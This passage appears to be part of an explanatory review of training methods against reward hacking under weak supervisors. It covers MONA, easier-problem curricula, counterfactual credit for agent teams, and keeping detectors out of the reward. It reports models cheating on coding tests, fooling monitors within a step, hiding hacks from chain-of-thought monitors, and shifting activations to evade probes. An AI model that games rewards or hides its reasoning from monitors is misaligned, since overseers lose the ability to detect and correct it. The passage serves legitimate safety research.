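Suppose a policy writes a test for a program and then writes the program, earning one point if the program passes. It passes a strict test 60% of the time and a trivial one every time. Ordinary training favours the trivial test because it earns the point more often. Under MONA, the later point doesn't affect how the policy learns to write tests, so it learns to write the kind the supervisor approves. The policy gains nothing from preparing an exploit if the supervisor can't see the value of the preparation.

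MONA's developers tested the method on writing tests and programs and on deciding loan applications, and the policy's true performance rose in both. But the supervisor in the programming task was effectively stronger than the policy, because the developers had prompted the policy to program badly to leave it room to improve. They expect a less capable supervisor to work as well there, since it only has to decide whether a single test is valid and correct. This is plausible for short tests, but they haven't shown it, and steps in a research project would be much harder to judge.

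The main drawback is that the policy learns a clever strategy only if the supervisor can recognise the value of each step. If judging a step is harder than thinking of it, the policy may achieve little that the supervisor couldn't have done alone. The policy can still fool the supervisor within a single step. Developers can't safely fix the supervisor by training it on final results, because it could then learn to accept whatever the stronger policy suggests, and its approval would no longer constrain the policy.

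### Starting with easier problems

Training on easier problems lets a policy earn reward through honest work more often. Wong and colleagues compared two sets of coding problems. At the start of training, the policy solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in all of the runs on hard problems and in 60% of those on easy ones. When it learned to cheat on easy problems, it did so about 70 steps later on average than on hard ones.

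One explanation is that the training algorithm rescales the rewards for each problem to the same spread. If the policy solves a problem honestly 20% of the time, a rare cheating answer that earns full reward scores about two standard deviations above average. If it solves the problem 49% of the time, the same answer scores only about one above, so training reinforces it less.

Easier problems also make a monitor's job easier. In these experiments, with a penalty as large as the reward for a correct program, honest work earned more on average than cheating when

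share solved honestly + share of cheating caught > 1 + share of honest answers wrongly flagged

If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, it has to catch more than 85% of cheating when the policy solves 20% of problems, but only 56% when the policy solves 49%.

Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the runs on easy problems and saw only minor changes, so the benefit may last. But they ran each version only ten times, with one small model, and most of the rewards came from tests or reference answers instead of a weaker judge. When the task was writing biographies, easier examples slightly worsened results with one type of monitor. Developers who want a policy to do hard work will also eventually have to train it on hard problems, and the loophole may still be there.

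### Dividing credit in a team

When several agents share a weak supervisor's reward, developers have to decide how much each agent gets. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford University student project by Park, compared ways to set these shares. Agents with 8 billion parameters solved coding problems while a frozen 3-billion-parameter monitor read their discussion and scored the result. The monitor had no access to the tests that measured whether the code worked.

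Under *counterfactual credit*, each agent's reward is the difference its contribution makes to the team's score. Suppose the monitor gives the team a score of 0.8. If replacing one agent's contribution with another sample lowers the score to 0.5, that agent's reward is 0.3. If the score stays at 0.8, its reward is zero.

| How agents were rewarded | Share of problems solved | Monitor's score | Score minus share solved |
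|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Three agents, each given the team's score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Three agents, each graded separately | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Three agents, with counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Counterfactual credit almost removed the excess reward. Park suggests that a reward tied to an agent's own effect is harder to exploit, but this can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that raises the monitor's score with empty talk should also earn credit. The monitor made this kind of mistake when it praised the team's discussion even though the code failed every test.

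The study is small, with five runs per method, 50 test problems and one pair of model sizes. Chance would not easily explain the difference in excess reward, but it is less certain that the team solves more problems than it would with a shared score. The monitor must also do an extra evaluation for every agent each time the team attempts a problem.

### Keeping a warning signal out of the reward

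A policy penalised for detected cheating can learn to hide the signs instead of stopping. The detector then raises fewer alarms and becomes less reliable. The same can happen when a predictor is retrained on the lies its detector catches.

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that GPT-4o could effectively spot reward hacking by a stronger reasoning model when it read that model's reasoning. This is one of the clearest cases of a weaker model supervising a stronger one, but developers would lose this check if the stronger model stopped writing down what it is doing.

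Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

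If hacks rose by the same 26% as those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen hacks fall from 89 to 80 and thought the problem was shrinking.

Detectors that read activations have the same weakness. When Wong and colleagues penalised answers flagged by a probe, the policy first found kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Its activations then changed so that the probe missed more. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented this change, but the policy still learned the kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Smaller penalties led to less evasion but often failed to stop the cheating.

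Developers can avoid much of this pressure by using at least one detector only to decide whether to keep a finished policy. Suppose half of all training runs produce a cheating policy, and the detector catches 80% of those with no false alarms. If developers discard every flagged policy and start again, about 17% of the policies they keep will cheat. That is far from safe, but no policy was trained on the detector's outputs, so the detector's error rate should stay about the same. The drawback is that developers must repeat training after every alarm.

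### Matching each choice to a failure

| Design choice | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the judge's errors on the policy's own answers | The judge does well on benchmarks but accepts this policy's mistakes | The policy finds new mistakes that the judge accepts |
| Use a judge from another family | The judge favours similar models or passes on hidden traits | Capable models from different families make the same mistakes |
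| Pay the policy to fool the supervisor in a test | Ordinary training misses a flaw by chance | The more reliable supervisor has the same flaw |
| Update the reward model with expert reviews | The reward model stops working as the policy changes | The expert can't judge the policy's work |
| Stop training early | Exploitation grows during long training | Nobody can find the right moment without true labels |
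| Reward single steps, as in MONA | The policy prepares exploits over several steps | The policy fools the supervisor within one step |
| Begin with easier problems | Cheating pays much better than honest work | The loophole remains when training moves to hard problems |
| Give each agent credit for its own effect | Agents share rewards they did little to earn | An agent earns credit by impressing the monitor |
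| Keep a detector out of training | The policy learns to hide from the detector | The detector misses some cheating from the start |
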